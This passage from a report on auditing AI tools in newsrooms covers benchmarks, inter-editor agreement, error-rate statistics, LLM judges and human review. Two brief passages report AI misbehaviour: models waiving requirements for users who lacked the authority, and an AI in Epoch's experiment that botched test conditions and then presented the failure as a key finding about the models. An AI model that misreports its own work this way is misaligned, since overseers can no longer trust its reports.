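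The researchers also tested whether users could get the models to waive a requirement without having the authority to do so. The models complied about 65% of the time when their instructions did not cover permissions. Adding explicit permissions cut this to about 6%, and also marking which text came from the user cut it further. The detailed results are less alarming than the abstract's statement that models' decisions and justifications "often diverge". All 93 decisions that an improper request reversed came with a new problem in the justification, compared with eight of the 2,098 decisions that stayed the same.

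The employer chooses the question and the permissions, so testing the model by itself would have missed the effects of both. However, the researchers deliberately left out recruiters' behaviour and hiring outcomes. They had no real recruiters to observe, though they could control the models' inputs. Galdón-Clavell had records of real decisions but could not examine how the platform worked. Lam and colleagues had changed the ads people saw and measured how they reacted, but neither of these audits did the same with staff.

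### Audits led by users

People who use a system every day may notice faults that auditors did not think to look for. Shen and colleagues call this everyday algorithm auditing. It typically starts when someone notices something odd and tells others. The group forms theories and tests them, and sometimes the company fixes the problem. Users of Booking.com, for example, began examining its rating system because the scores were not what they expected. On Yelp, small business owners investigated whether the site's review filter treated them worse if they did not buy advertising.

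Experts can miss such problems because they do not share users' cultural background, as when the image-captioning team overlooked mosques and synagogues, or because they cannot foresee how people will use the system. At the regional site, a product manager checking headlines might look for invented facts, while the reporter who covers the council would notice that "consult" had become "close".

The evidence that users find what experts miss comes mainly from case studies. Shen and colleagues chose cases where users had found something to investigate, so we cannot tell from their paper how many suspicions were mistaken or how many faults nobody noticed. Users' reports are therefore better for finding problems than for estimating how common they are. A newsroom could give staff and readers a simple way to report a misleading headline, and let colleagues see the reports so that they can look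 for similar cases. It could then measure the error rate on a random sample of headlines.

### The work of getting a usable answer

Users also know how much effort a good answer took, which the final text does not show. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that collects conversations with ChatGPT, along with the user's purpose, a satisfaction rating and an account of how the conversation went. Danaë Metaxa also worked on the advertising study, but here the researchers only observed. Over two weeks, 26 students submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them.

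Students gave an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1% of the conversations failed to achieve what the student wanted. Students sent an average of 6.11 messages in failed conversations, compared with 3.12 in successful ones. Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single message. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, despite noting that about a tenth of the answers were inaccurate. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation can be a sign of difficulty rather than engagement.

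A vendor's usage statistics could therefore be misleading. If journalists send a drafting tool twice as many messages this month, they may be finding it useful or struggling to make it do what they want. Writing and editing took 5.88 messages on average, more than any other common task in the study. ChatGPT misunderstood the request in 15 of the 45 failures, making this the most frequent kind. Factual errors accounted for seven, but that is probably an undercount because students could report only the errors they noticed.

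The participants were students who chose which conversations to submit, and only 16 conversations concerned jobs or careers, so the failure rate does not carry over to a newsroom. The number of messages is also hard to interpret, since a difficult task may both take longer and fail more often. The study is mainly useful for showing that an auditor should ask what the user was trying to do, as well as whether they were satisfied.

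### A design for the headline tool

Suppose the regional site wants to know whether putting the model's draft straight into the headline field leads to more misleading headlines than showing it in a side panel. It has already chosen its criterion, that the article must support every claim in the headline. For the first two weeks it changes nothing and records how editors use the tool:

| What to record | Why |
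|---|---|
| The original draft, the model version and the instruction | To tell a change in the tool from a change in the editing |
| The published headline | To see which errors editors corrected, missed or added |
| Whether the editor opened the article | To see whether the editor could have checked the draft against it |
| Requests for another draft, and time spent | To measure the work the tool creates |
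| Later corrections | To find errors that everyone missed |

The site then has its publishing system choose at random, for each shift, whether drafts appear in the headline field, in a side panel or not at all. Shifts with drafts in the headline field keep the old arrangement and serve as the comparison group that the advertising study lacked. Shifts without drafts show how often editors write misleading headlines unaided, which the site needs to know before it blames the tool.

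The fairest comparison is between shifts the same editors work with different displays. Comparing the night desk with the features desk would mix the effect of the display with differences in stories, staff and deadlines. Two editors who did not write the headlines should judge them without knowing which display was in use. The site should also interview some staff, because its logs would not show an editor phoning the reporter or pasting the article into a chatbot on a personal phone.

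Misleading headlines may be too rare for a small site to detect an improvement quickly. In the earlier invented example, 2.1% of the night desk's headlines were wrong. If the side panel halved that rate, the site would need about 2,200 headlines under each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 40 headlines a day, the comparison would take nearly four months.

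Measuring a more common behaviour would take less time. If editors published 60% of drafts unchanged when they appeared in the headline field but only 45% when they appeared in the side panel, about 170 headlines under each display, or nine days of publishing, would be enough to detect the difference. Both calculations treat headlines as independent, but headlines from the same editor or shift tend to be alike, so the site would need more. A draft published unchanged may also be a good one, so the site would still have to check a sample against the articles.

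An audit should not plant false drafts in the live system to save time, because an editor might publish one. Researchers can more safely use experiments away from live news to test whether reviewers follow wrong machine advice.

### When an audit becomes surveillance

The log used to check whether a side panel works also shows which editor is slowest and who published the headline about the libraries, so staff have reason to worry about how managers might use it. Selbst and colleagues note that groups in an organisation often use new technology to reinforce their power, typically when management buys software to monitor subordinates.

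Surveillance can also spoil the audit, because people change their behaviour in response to a measure, as when researchers try to increase their publication counts. Editors can improve the figures without improving the headlines. If they know that managers count unchanged drafts, they can alter a word in each one, and if they have to open every article, they can open it without reading it.

One reply is to collect data only from people who consent. Participants in the advertising study could inspect everything the extension had collected, delete any item and leave whenever they liked. Only 62 of the 244 deleted anything, and half of those deleted no more than nine ads. The students in the ChatGPT study submitted only the conversations they chose and could delete them later. Both studies still produced results, even though participants had this control over their data.

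However, those participants were volunteers, and the researchers did not decide their pay or promotion. An editor may find it hard to refuse an employer's request. If editors can refuse without consequences, the most worried or overworked may opt out, and the auditors would lose the people they most need to hear from. Agreeing the terms with staff representatives beforehand would help, as long as individuals can still refuse.

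Another reply is to aggregate the results, reporting them for groups instead of individuals. The auditor can replace names with random codes, which still allow comparisons between one editor's shifts, and report only the average for each display. This works badly on a night desk with one editor per shift, because anyone with the rota can tell who was on duty. The site could combine results from several weeks and desks, and have a university researcher or another outsider hold the detailed logs. Managers would receive only the combined results, under a written agreement that nobody may use the data for appraisal or discipline and that the outsider will delete it on a fixed date.

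Keeping no records also has drawbacks for staff. Because Barcelona Activa did not record its analysts' searches, nobody could tell whether the analysts or the platform had caused the disparities, so the analysts could not clear themselves. The objection is strong against permanent logs that name staff, but much weaker against a trial of a few months on terms that staff have helped to write.

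## What should a newsroom test, and who sets the standard?

The headline trial needs only one criterion, whether the article supports the headline. A newsroom that also uses a model to search documents, summarise reports or suggest stories needs a different criterion for each job. Newsrooms may be tempted to use the benchmark scores that providers publish with every new model instead, because they are free and easy to compare.

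### Why a benchmark score is a poor guide

*Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes two common criticisms of benchmarks. A benchmark has poor construct validity if it does not measure what it claims to. For example, an exam meant to test legal reasoning might mostly test memory of legal terms. It has poor ecological validity if its tasks differ from the way people use a model. An exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a reporter may upload a 90-page council budget with two tables missing and ask what has changed since last year. The benchmark's answers may also have been in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

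Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies progress in AI, has graded models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in Epoch's index of benchmark results. Leading on benchmarks therefore did not mean that a model could do the work to Epoch's standard.

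*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round, in October 2026, that used 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded each result against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The best models in that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented this as a key finding about the models.

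A newsroom could write a similar rubric for a report on a council meeting, with items for the votes, the names and the difference between proposals and decisions. Some items have to be mandatory, whatever the average score, because a report that meets nine items out of ten but wrongly says the council has closed two libraries is unpublishable.

Epoch's scores come from one organisation and a few tasks that its staff chose. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, so the average leaves out some work that AI can already do. A newsroom can copy the method, but it should not expect the same numbers.

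### What journalists want to measure

Li and colleagues held a day-long workshop in the United States, where they asked 23 practitioners how they would test models for journalism. They invited people who already had experience with generative AI in news. Ten worked for established news organisations and five were academics, but only one came from local media.

The researchers chose six uses of AI for discussion: extracting information, searching by meaning, summarising, turning content into other formats, background research and fact-checking. They also chose six values: accuracy, transparency, expressing uncertainty, accountability, objectivity and timeliness. Groups of three or four people spent 90 minutes on each topic, working out how they would tell whether a model had done well.

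They ran into four obstacles:

- **Context.** The right measure depends on who will use the output. Length and reader engagement matter in a summary for the public, but a reporter reading a summary for research cares more about bias and where each claim came from.
- **Values.** Journalists' values can conflict, and their meaning changes with the task. Some participants would accept lower accuracy in an internal tool than in a public one. Others noted that working faster could mean less checking.
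- **Data.** Participants preferred to test models on their own material, but worried that technology companies would train on any test they published. They also lacked the time to prepare good examples.
- **Differences between organisations.** Newsrooms have different legal rules, styles and commercial aims, and their staff vary in how well they write prompts.

Some participants wanted a standard benchmark for the whole industry, partly to help them decide whether to adopt a new model. Many others preferred a "cookbook" for designing their own tests, and Li and colleagues built a prototype consisting of three notebooks, documents that combine explanations with runnable code. Each notebook uses the data behind a published investigation, such as The Markup's report on banned goods on Amazon. The reporters had already classified this data by hand, so their judgments serve as the answer key.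 One notebook also checks how a model handles cases the reporters had marked "unsure".

A newsroom can replace the data, prompt or measure with its own, but all three notebooks cover extracting information, which is fairly easy to score because there is usually a right answer. They do not help much with summaries, where newsrooms and individual reporters differ in style. The researchers also asked workshop participants for internal data. Some were willing to share it for research, but no organisation would let the researchers publish it.

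The regional site could start with one line for each job it gives a model:

| Job | What counts as a failure | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting headlines | A claim the article does not support | Two editors compare headlines with articles |
| Searching council papers | A relevant document missing from the results | Compare with a search that a reporter has done by hand |
| Summarising a report for a reporter | Leaving out a finding that would change the story | The reporter reads the full report for a sample of summaries |
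| Extracting quotations | Any change to the words | A program compares them with the source |

### A tool that finds stories

Even one tool may need several measures. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick out leads from trade-press articles for a reporter who covers AI in newsrooms. Three of the researchers identified 75 leads in 20 articles and rated each from 1 to 5 for newsworthiness. They then gave the same articles and instruction to five OpenAI models.

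They measured recall, the share of the 75 leads that a model found, and precision, the share of its suggestions that were real leads. F1 combines the two in a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if both are high.

| Model and version date | Leads found | False leads | F1 | Same newsworthiness rating as the researchers' average | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 51 | 7 | 0.77 | 14% | 76% |
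| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 65 | 11 | 0.86 | 16% | 72% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 65 | 2 | 0.92 | 46% | 92% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 72 | 7 | 0.94 | 44% | 86% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 60 | 24 | 0.75 | 37% | 80% |

The newest model had the lowest F1, which is another reason not to assume that a better general model will be better at a particular job. The researchers used one prompt for all five models, so a different prompt might have changed the ranking.

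The models were much worse at judging newsworthiness. Coming within one point of the researchers' rating is easy on a five-point scale. A tool that gave every lead the researchers' average rating would have had a smaller squared error than any of the models, but would have been useless for choosing between stories.

The researchers then ran o3 on live articles for a week. It extracted 274 leads from 89 articles, and one of the authors, a reporter on this beat, reviewed 20 of them. The average ratings were close, at 3.27 for the tool and 3.47 for the reporter, but the two gave the same rating only about a quarter of the time. The reporter agreed with half of the tool's high ratings. The tool gave high ratings to vague ideas such as "AI-driven investigative tools", which the reporter could not pursue without more detail. Still, three of the leads that both rated highly were new to the reporter,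 and a typical run cost about 15 cents. The tool could therefore be worthwhile as a first filter, provided nobody treats its ratings as editorial decisions.

### Measuring whether editors agree

The models had a difficult target because the three researchers barely agreed about newsworthiness. Hagar and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which scores agreement between two people so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They found values between 0.034 and 0.290.

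As an invented example, suppose two editors at the regional site judge the same 100 headlines:

| | Editor B: misleading | Editor B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Editor A: misleading** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Editor A: fine** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 headlines, so their observed agreement is 0.90. But each editor calls 10% of headlines misleading. If they had picked those headlines at random, they would still have agreed 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

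κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The two editors agreed on only five of the 15 headlines that at least one of them called misleading. If the site used only Editor A's judgments as its answer key, a model that always agreed with Editor B would appear to make many mistakes.

Kappa can also be misleading when almost every answer is the same. If the editors had each called half the headlines misleading, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. At the other extreme, *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) reports a test with 99.8% agreement and a kappa of only 0.523. A newsroom should therefore keep the full table as well as the kappa. For ratings from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

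When agreement is low, the editors should discuss the headlines they disagreed on, rewrite the criterion and mark a new set. For example, they might decide whether "Libraries face closure" is acceptable when the council has only voted to consult. This will not always produce agreement. In *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025), 27 editors from European public broadcasters rated articles on qualities such as diversity and in-depth analysis. Although they received written definitions and a briefing beforehand, the highest and lowest scores for an article were typically about two points apart.

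Mel and Noir compared eight LLMs with the editors' average and found promising agreement. An average over many people can be stable even when individuals disagree a lot. If the reliability of one editor's ratings is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of 20 such editors has a reliability of about 0.83. A model could match that average well and still regularly disagree with whichever editor is on duty.

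### Old labels and new stories

An answer key can also be out of date. In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI* (2025), Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues audited a program that assigns topics to news articles. It had learned from New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, which the newspaper's staff had labelled. One label, used on 22,332 articles, was "blacks", a term that now sounds dated and othering.

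The researchers used four sets of articles: 5,000 training articles with the label, 5,000 without it, and two sets from April 2023, one of 437 articles from Black US media and one of 8,163 from national US outlets. For each article, the program gave the label a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers treated anything above 0.2 as a match. They took 20 matching articles from each set and made small changes to the words to see which ones affected the score. They also read the 25 highest-scoring articles in each set.

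Words such as "racism", "minorities" and "Hispanic" made the program more likely to apply the label. The highest-scoring articles from the national outlets and from the labelled training set focused heavily on police, courts and discrimination. Among the articles that matched, those from Black media scored lower than those in any other set. The program had apparently learned how one newspaper used to write about Black Americans, and it recognised other kinds of coverage less confidently.

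The researchers also chose some recent articles to look for specific failures. A Fox News story about anti-Asian discrimination during the pandemic scored 0.35, mainly because it contained the word "racism", while a CNN story on the same subject scored 0.04. Three stories about Black Lives Matter scored between 0.65 and 0.77. A fourth scored only 0.02 because it mostly used the abbreviation "BLM".

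These examples show how the program can fail, but not how often, because the researchers picked them by hand. The program is also much simpler than a current LLM, which would probably recognise "BLM". The risk is greater for a newsroom that trains a tool on its own archive or tests one against old labels. The test should include recent articles, because old articles with old labels would mostly test whether the tool can repeat past decisions. It should also report results separately for different communities and periods.

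### How public broadcasters graded AI assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is the largest of these tests. It examined AI assistants that answer the public's questions about news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, collecting answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. At that time, ChatGPT used GPT-4o by default and Gemini used 2.5 Flash.

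The broadcasters asked 30 questions based on real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" They told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and temporarily removed any technical blocks on the assistants. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked accuracy, sourcing, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions of its own, and whether it gave enough context. They rated each criterion as no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

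Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. The assistants ranked differently depending on the criterion:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini was by far the worst overall, but it had the fewest significant problems with factual accuracy. Its poor overall result was mostly due to sourcing problems. For instance, it answered a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute by quoting a satirical Radio France segment as if it were serious, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. A newsroom that wants an assistant to find sources should worry about this. The 72% figure is much less relevant to a headline tool that works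 only from an article the newsroom supplies.

The choice of questions also affected the results. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the Myanmar death toll, but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. This makes progress hard to measure. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. But the broadcasters had to choose the later questions further in advance, so they probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

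The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they used the findings to call for more control over their content and for action by regulators. Hiding the assistants' names protected against favouring one company, but not against being too strict with all of them. Each broadcaster's project team checked every issue that its journalists had marked as significant, which was a partial safeguard.

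DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, says the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, August 2026) describes a newer test with a different purpose, in which the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether the 45% has fallen, because spotting a false premise is a different task from answering an ordinary question with correct sources.

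### What it means to find no errors

A newsroom testing a narrower tool may find no errors. If the regional site checks 300 quotations extracted by a model and all of them are correct, the true error rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed errors by chance.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate at 95% confidence is the one that would produce no errors 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a value of *p* close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 outputs contain no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

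| Outputs checked, with no errors | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on how the newsroom uses the output. If the site publishes 40 extracted quotations a day, nearly three a week would be wrong. The same rate might not matter for internal search results.

The rule applies only to outputs like those in the sample. A test on 300 press releases would not support any limit on the error rate for court reports, and 300 quotations from the same three speeches would provide much less evidence than 300 from different articles. The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every error, which they may not. If they find even one error in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

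### Can a model grade another model?

Checking 3,000 outputs by hand is expensive, so many developers use another LLM to grade them, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge might receive an article and a headline, label the headline as supported or unsupported by the article, and give a reason.

Shergadwala, who works for the business software company Workday, tested how consistent such judges are. He used two simulated human-resources tools, one for writing performance reviews and one for career statements. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which are now old, produced 320 texts and then judged whether each text followed its instructions. Each model judged every text 90 times, at the setting meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible.

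The judges gave the same yes-or-no verdict more than 99% of the time, but their reasons were much less stable. When they checked whether a performance review was within its word limit, the most common reason appeared in only about 19% of runs. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another but pass the text both times, so an editor who saw only the verdicts would think the judge was reliable.

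Some of this instability is acceptable. If an LLM judge calls a text action-oriented because of the word "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next, both reasons could be good. But if it gives two different word counts for the same text, at least one is wrong. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything that code can check, and reserving LLM judges for questions such as tone. In a newsroom, code could check the length of a headline and the wording of quotations.

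The study measured consistency, but a judge can be consistently wrong. For example, a judge that approved every headline would be perfectly consistent. A judge can also be biased, like the models in the hiring audit described earlier, which favoured whichever résumé appeared second.

Before using a judge, the regional site could test it on headlines its editors have already marked. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 headlines are misleading, and the judge flags 24 of them along with 97 of the 970 acceptable ones. Editors could review the 121 flagged headlines instead of all 1,000 and find most of the misleading ones. But if the site used the share of headlines flagged as its error rate, it would report 12% instead of 3%. It would also need to keep checking a random sample of the headlines the judge passed, because the judge missed six misleading ones.

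### Who writes the standard?

All these measurements depend on someone deciding what good work is. Participants in the journalism workshop asked who counts as an expert, and mentioned editorial staff, the legal team and the audience. An organisation can have its own staff write the standard, but writing it does not necessarily give them control over the tool.

*Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a Nordic online encyclopedia that was building a chatbot to use its articles to answer questions. The chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so editors cannot approve answers before readers see them. The researchers wanted to turn the editors' judgment into rules the system could follow.

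Four senior editors attended each of two workshops. At the first, in late 2025, the editors worried about outdated articles and about the chatbot's formal tone, which did not suit its young users. They had a sense of what the tone should be but could not define it precisely enough for developers.

The second workshop, in spring 2026, therefore started from examples. Each editor chose three of 20 real answers and edited them beforehand. One answer about a form of neurodivergence contained nothing untrue, but left out context that would have kept it from reinforcing prejudice. In another, the user had asked about train departures, and the chatbot gave a history of the stations before explaining that it was not suited to such questions. The group discussed the edits and drew up a list of principles.

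The researchers then showed the editors four answers deliberately generated in unsuitable styles, including one like a social media post with emojis. The editors strongly disliked them, and their reactions revealed rules that nobody had stated before, such as not addressing the reader directly. A newsroom could do the same by showing its editors deliberately bad headlines and asking what is wrong with each.

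The result was five values, such as "Do not talk down to the reader", and twelve more specific rules. Developers changed the chatbot's format to match. Its answers became impersonal and began with a summary, followed by more detail for those who wanted it.

However, management owned the project and could override the standard or quietly lower its priority without asking the editors. Enni and colleagues conclude that the editors could influence the design but had no power over it. They suggest making editors formal co-owners, requiring an editorial process for any change to the standard, and regularly reviewing the chatbot's answers.

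One can reasonably argue against giving editors the final say. The encyclopedia's managers cared more about reaching young and less educated readers, while the editors were willing to lose some readers to keep the right tone. Four senior editors may not represent their colleagues, let alone the public. Enni and colleagues propose that editors set the outer limits, and that managers, designers and users help decide what happens within them. That seems sensible for accuracy and tone but would be harder to apply to political slant, where editors may disagree about the limits.

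The encyclopedia's editors at least worked for the organisation that ran the chatbot. The public broadcasters had even less power over the assistants they tested. EBU and BBC staff compiled a list of errors from the test, including an over-confident tone and inaccurate claims about sources, and the broadcasters published it in a toolkit, which the technology companies are free to ignore. Epoch both wrote its own standard and decided which tasks to give to models, so when a model could make acceptable charts, Epoch partly automated that work.

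The regional site is in a similar position to Epoch regarding its own use of the tool. It cannot make the provider retrain the model, but it can decide what an acceptable headline is and stop using the tool if too many fail. Its editors could write down the criterion and the maximum error rate before the test, so nobody is tempted to relax them after seeing the results. The site should also record who can change either one, and name an editor who can switch the tool off without asking the team that built it.

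## Does editors' review catch the model's mistakes?

Newsrooms usually rely on an editor to apply their standards to each draft. *The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) cites a review of newsroom AI guidelines from 17 countries, almost all of which insist on human supervision. Norway's public broadcaster NRK, for example, tells journalists to check AI-written summaries line by line, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Norway's public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*. That was probably manageable in May 2024, when 89 NRK articles carried summaries in one week. But the rule doesn't show how many mistakes the journalists find, and an auditor needs to know that as much as the model's error rate.

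### The arithmetic of review

The earlier comparison of the features and night desks multiplied the model's error rate by the share of errors that editors missed. Including the number of outputs turns that rate into a count:

published errors = outputs × model error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a newsroom replaces its summarising tool with a better one and uses it more. These numbers are invented:

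| | Summaries a month | Model error rate | Errors caught | Published errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 4% | 75% | 10 |
| New model | 3,000 | 2% | 60% | 24 |

The new model makes errors half as often, and someone who reads a single summary is slightly less likely to be misled (0.8% instead of 1%). But the newsroom now handles three times as many summaries, so it publishes 24 errors a month instead of 10. To stay at 10, its editors would have to catch 83% of the model's errors despite the heavier workload.

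The catch rate can fall even if editors read as carefully as before. If they have time to read only four in five summaries and still catch 75% of the errors in those, they catch 60% of errors overall. A better model may also make mistakes that are harder to see. It might stop misspelling councillors' names, which any editor would notice, but still occasionally write "close" instead of "consult".

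The formula counts a wrong middle initial and a false accusation as one error each, so a newsroom should apply it separately to serious errors. It also assumes that editors never introduce mistakes.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A newsroom can measure its catch rate most directly by giving editors drafts that contain known errors and counting how many they find. It can't work out the rate from published corrections, because those include only the errors that somebody noticed.

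If editors catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. For the old model in the table, which makes 40 errors a month, about six to 16 errors would be published each month. Planting 160 errors and catching 120 would narrow the interval to about 68% to 81%. The newsroom would need to plant about 150 errors per shift to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a day shift that catches 75% and a night shift that catches 60%. As in the headline trial, the real uncertainty is somewhat larger because results from the same editor tend to be similar.

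The test should take place in a copy of the publishing system with no connection to the live site. The regional site could run it like this:

1. Take old articles and their summaries, and insert mistakes of the kind the tool has really made, including omissions.
2. Mix 40 faulty summaries with 360 sound ones. If half were faulty, editors would become more suspicious than they are on a normal shift.
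3. Give editors the time they usually have, at the hours they usually work. At two minutes each, 400 summaries would take eight editors about 100 minutes apiece.
4. Count the sound summaries that editors wrongly "corrected" as well as the errors they caught. An editor who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.
5. Delete the faulty summaries afterwards, so that no archive search can find them.

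Editors should know that they are being tested, which will probably make them more careful than usual, so the result is likely to overstate how well they usually catch mistakes. The newsroom could also ask editors how sure they are of each judgment, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) did when it had people rate the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. This matters because an editor who misses an error but feels confident will not ask a colleague for a second opinion.

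Another method needs no planted errors. Two editors separately check the same real summaries before publication. Suppose the first finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, with 15 errors found by both. The first editor caught 15 of the second's 20, which suggests that the first editor catches 75% of errors and that the summaries contain about 32 in total. This works only if the two editors' misses are unrelated. If some errors are hard for anyone to spot, the method will overestimate both editors' catch rates.

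### Experiments on following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A headline tool that fills in the field automatically has the same weakness, because an editor has to do extra work to replace the draft but none to accept it.

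The Reuters Institute cites three studies by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, with 1,372 participants in total. People adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and their confidence still rose.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether human reviewers would correct a racially biased hiring tool. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally well qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified. Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations from a simulated AI system whose bias the researchers controlled.

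Because everyone had to pick three people, a participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| Simulated AI advice | Share of advice favouring white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
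| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Even people who said the advice was poor or unimportant to their decision changed their choices under some conditions. An auditor therefore can't rely on asking editors whether the tool influences them.

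The experiment is weaker evidence against human review than the 90% figure suggests. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the machine was a reasonable way to break a tie, and no single choice was wrong. The bias was a pattern across many decisions, and a person making only four of them could hardly see it. The machine also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so we do not know how many people would have rejected plainly bad advice. In a newsroom, the closest parallel is probably slant. An editor may reasonably approve each of 200 summaries without noticing that nearly all of them put the government's side first.

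### Review by journalists

In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) followed a simulated newsroom for 14 weeks. Five journalism students used a tool built on GPT-4 to turn articles into short video scripts, and an editor from the research team reviewed each video. The students made 26 videos, and the editor asked for changes to the first version of all but three.

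She identified 15 major problems, which required reshooting the whole video, and 19 minor ones. The AI tool had introduced 11 of the major problems and 15 of the minor ones. The students had let these through even though they had to speak the lines aloud on camera. When the editor asked why they had kept phrases such as "a comedy of wonders", they typically said the phrases had seemed OK. Two professional television journalists who tried the tool for four weeks also accepted poor suggestions.

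Of the 34 problems, 26 came from the tool, which is less surprising given that the students used it for 20 of the 26 videos. Most of the problems concerned tone, length or clarity, and few were factual. Nobody checked what the editor had missed, so the study gives no catch rate for her. It does suggest that the person who worked with the tool should not be the only reviewer. The students were new to writing scripts for social media, and Wang and colleagues think the students treated the tool as the expert.

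The evidence that human checking can work is stronger in medicine. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a finding that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors have an advantage because they usually remember the appointment. A reporter checking a summary of their own article has a similar advantage, but a night editor checking a summary of someone else's article does not.

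Careful checking also takes time. In one simulation that the review cites, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that speed, editing the 3,000 monthly summaries in the earlier example would take 225 hours.

Omissions seem to be the hardest errors to catch, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) found that news practitioners checked what the AI gave them but not necessarily what it left out. An editor who reads only the summary cannot notice a missing sentence, and is more likely to notice one after reading the article and noting its main points before opening the summary.

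### Three failures and where they happened

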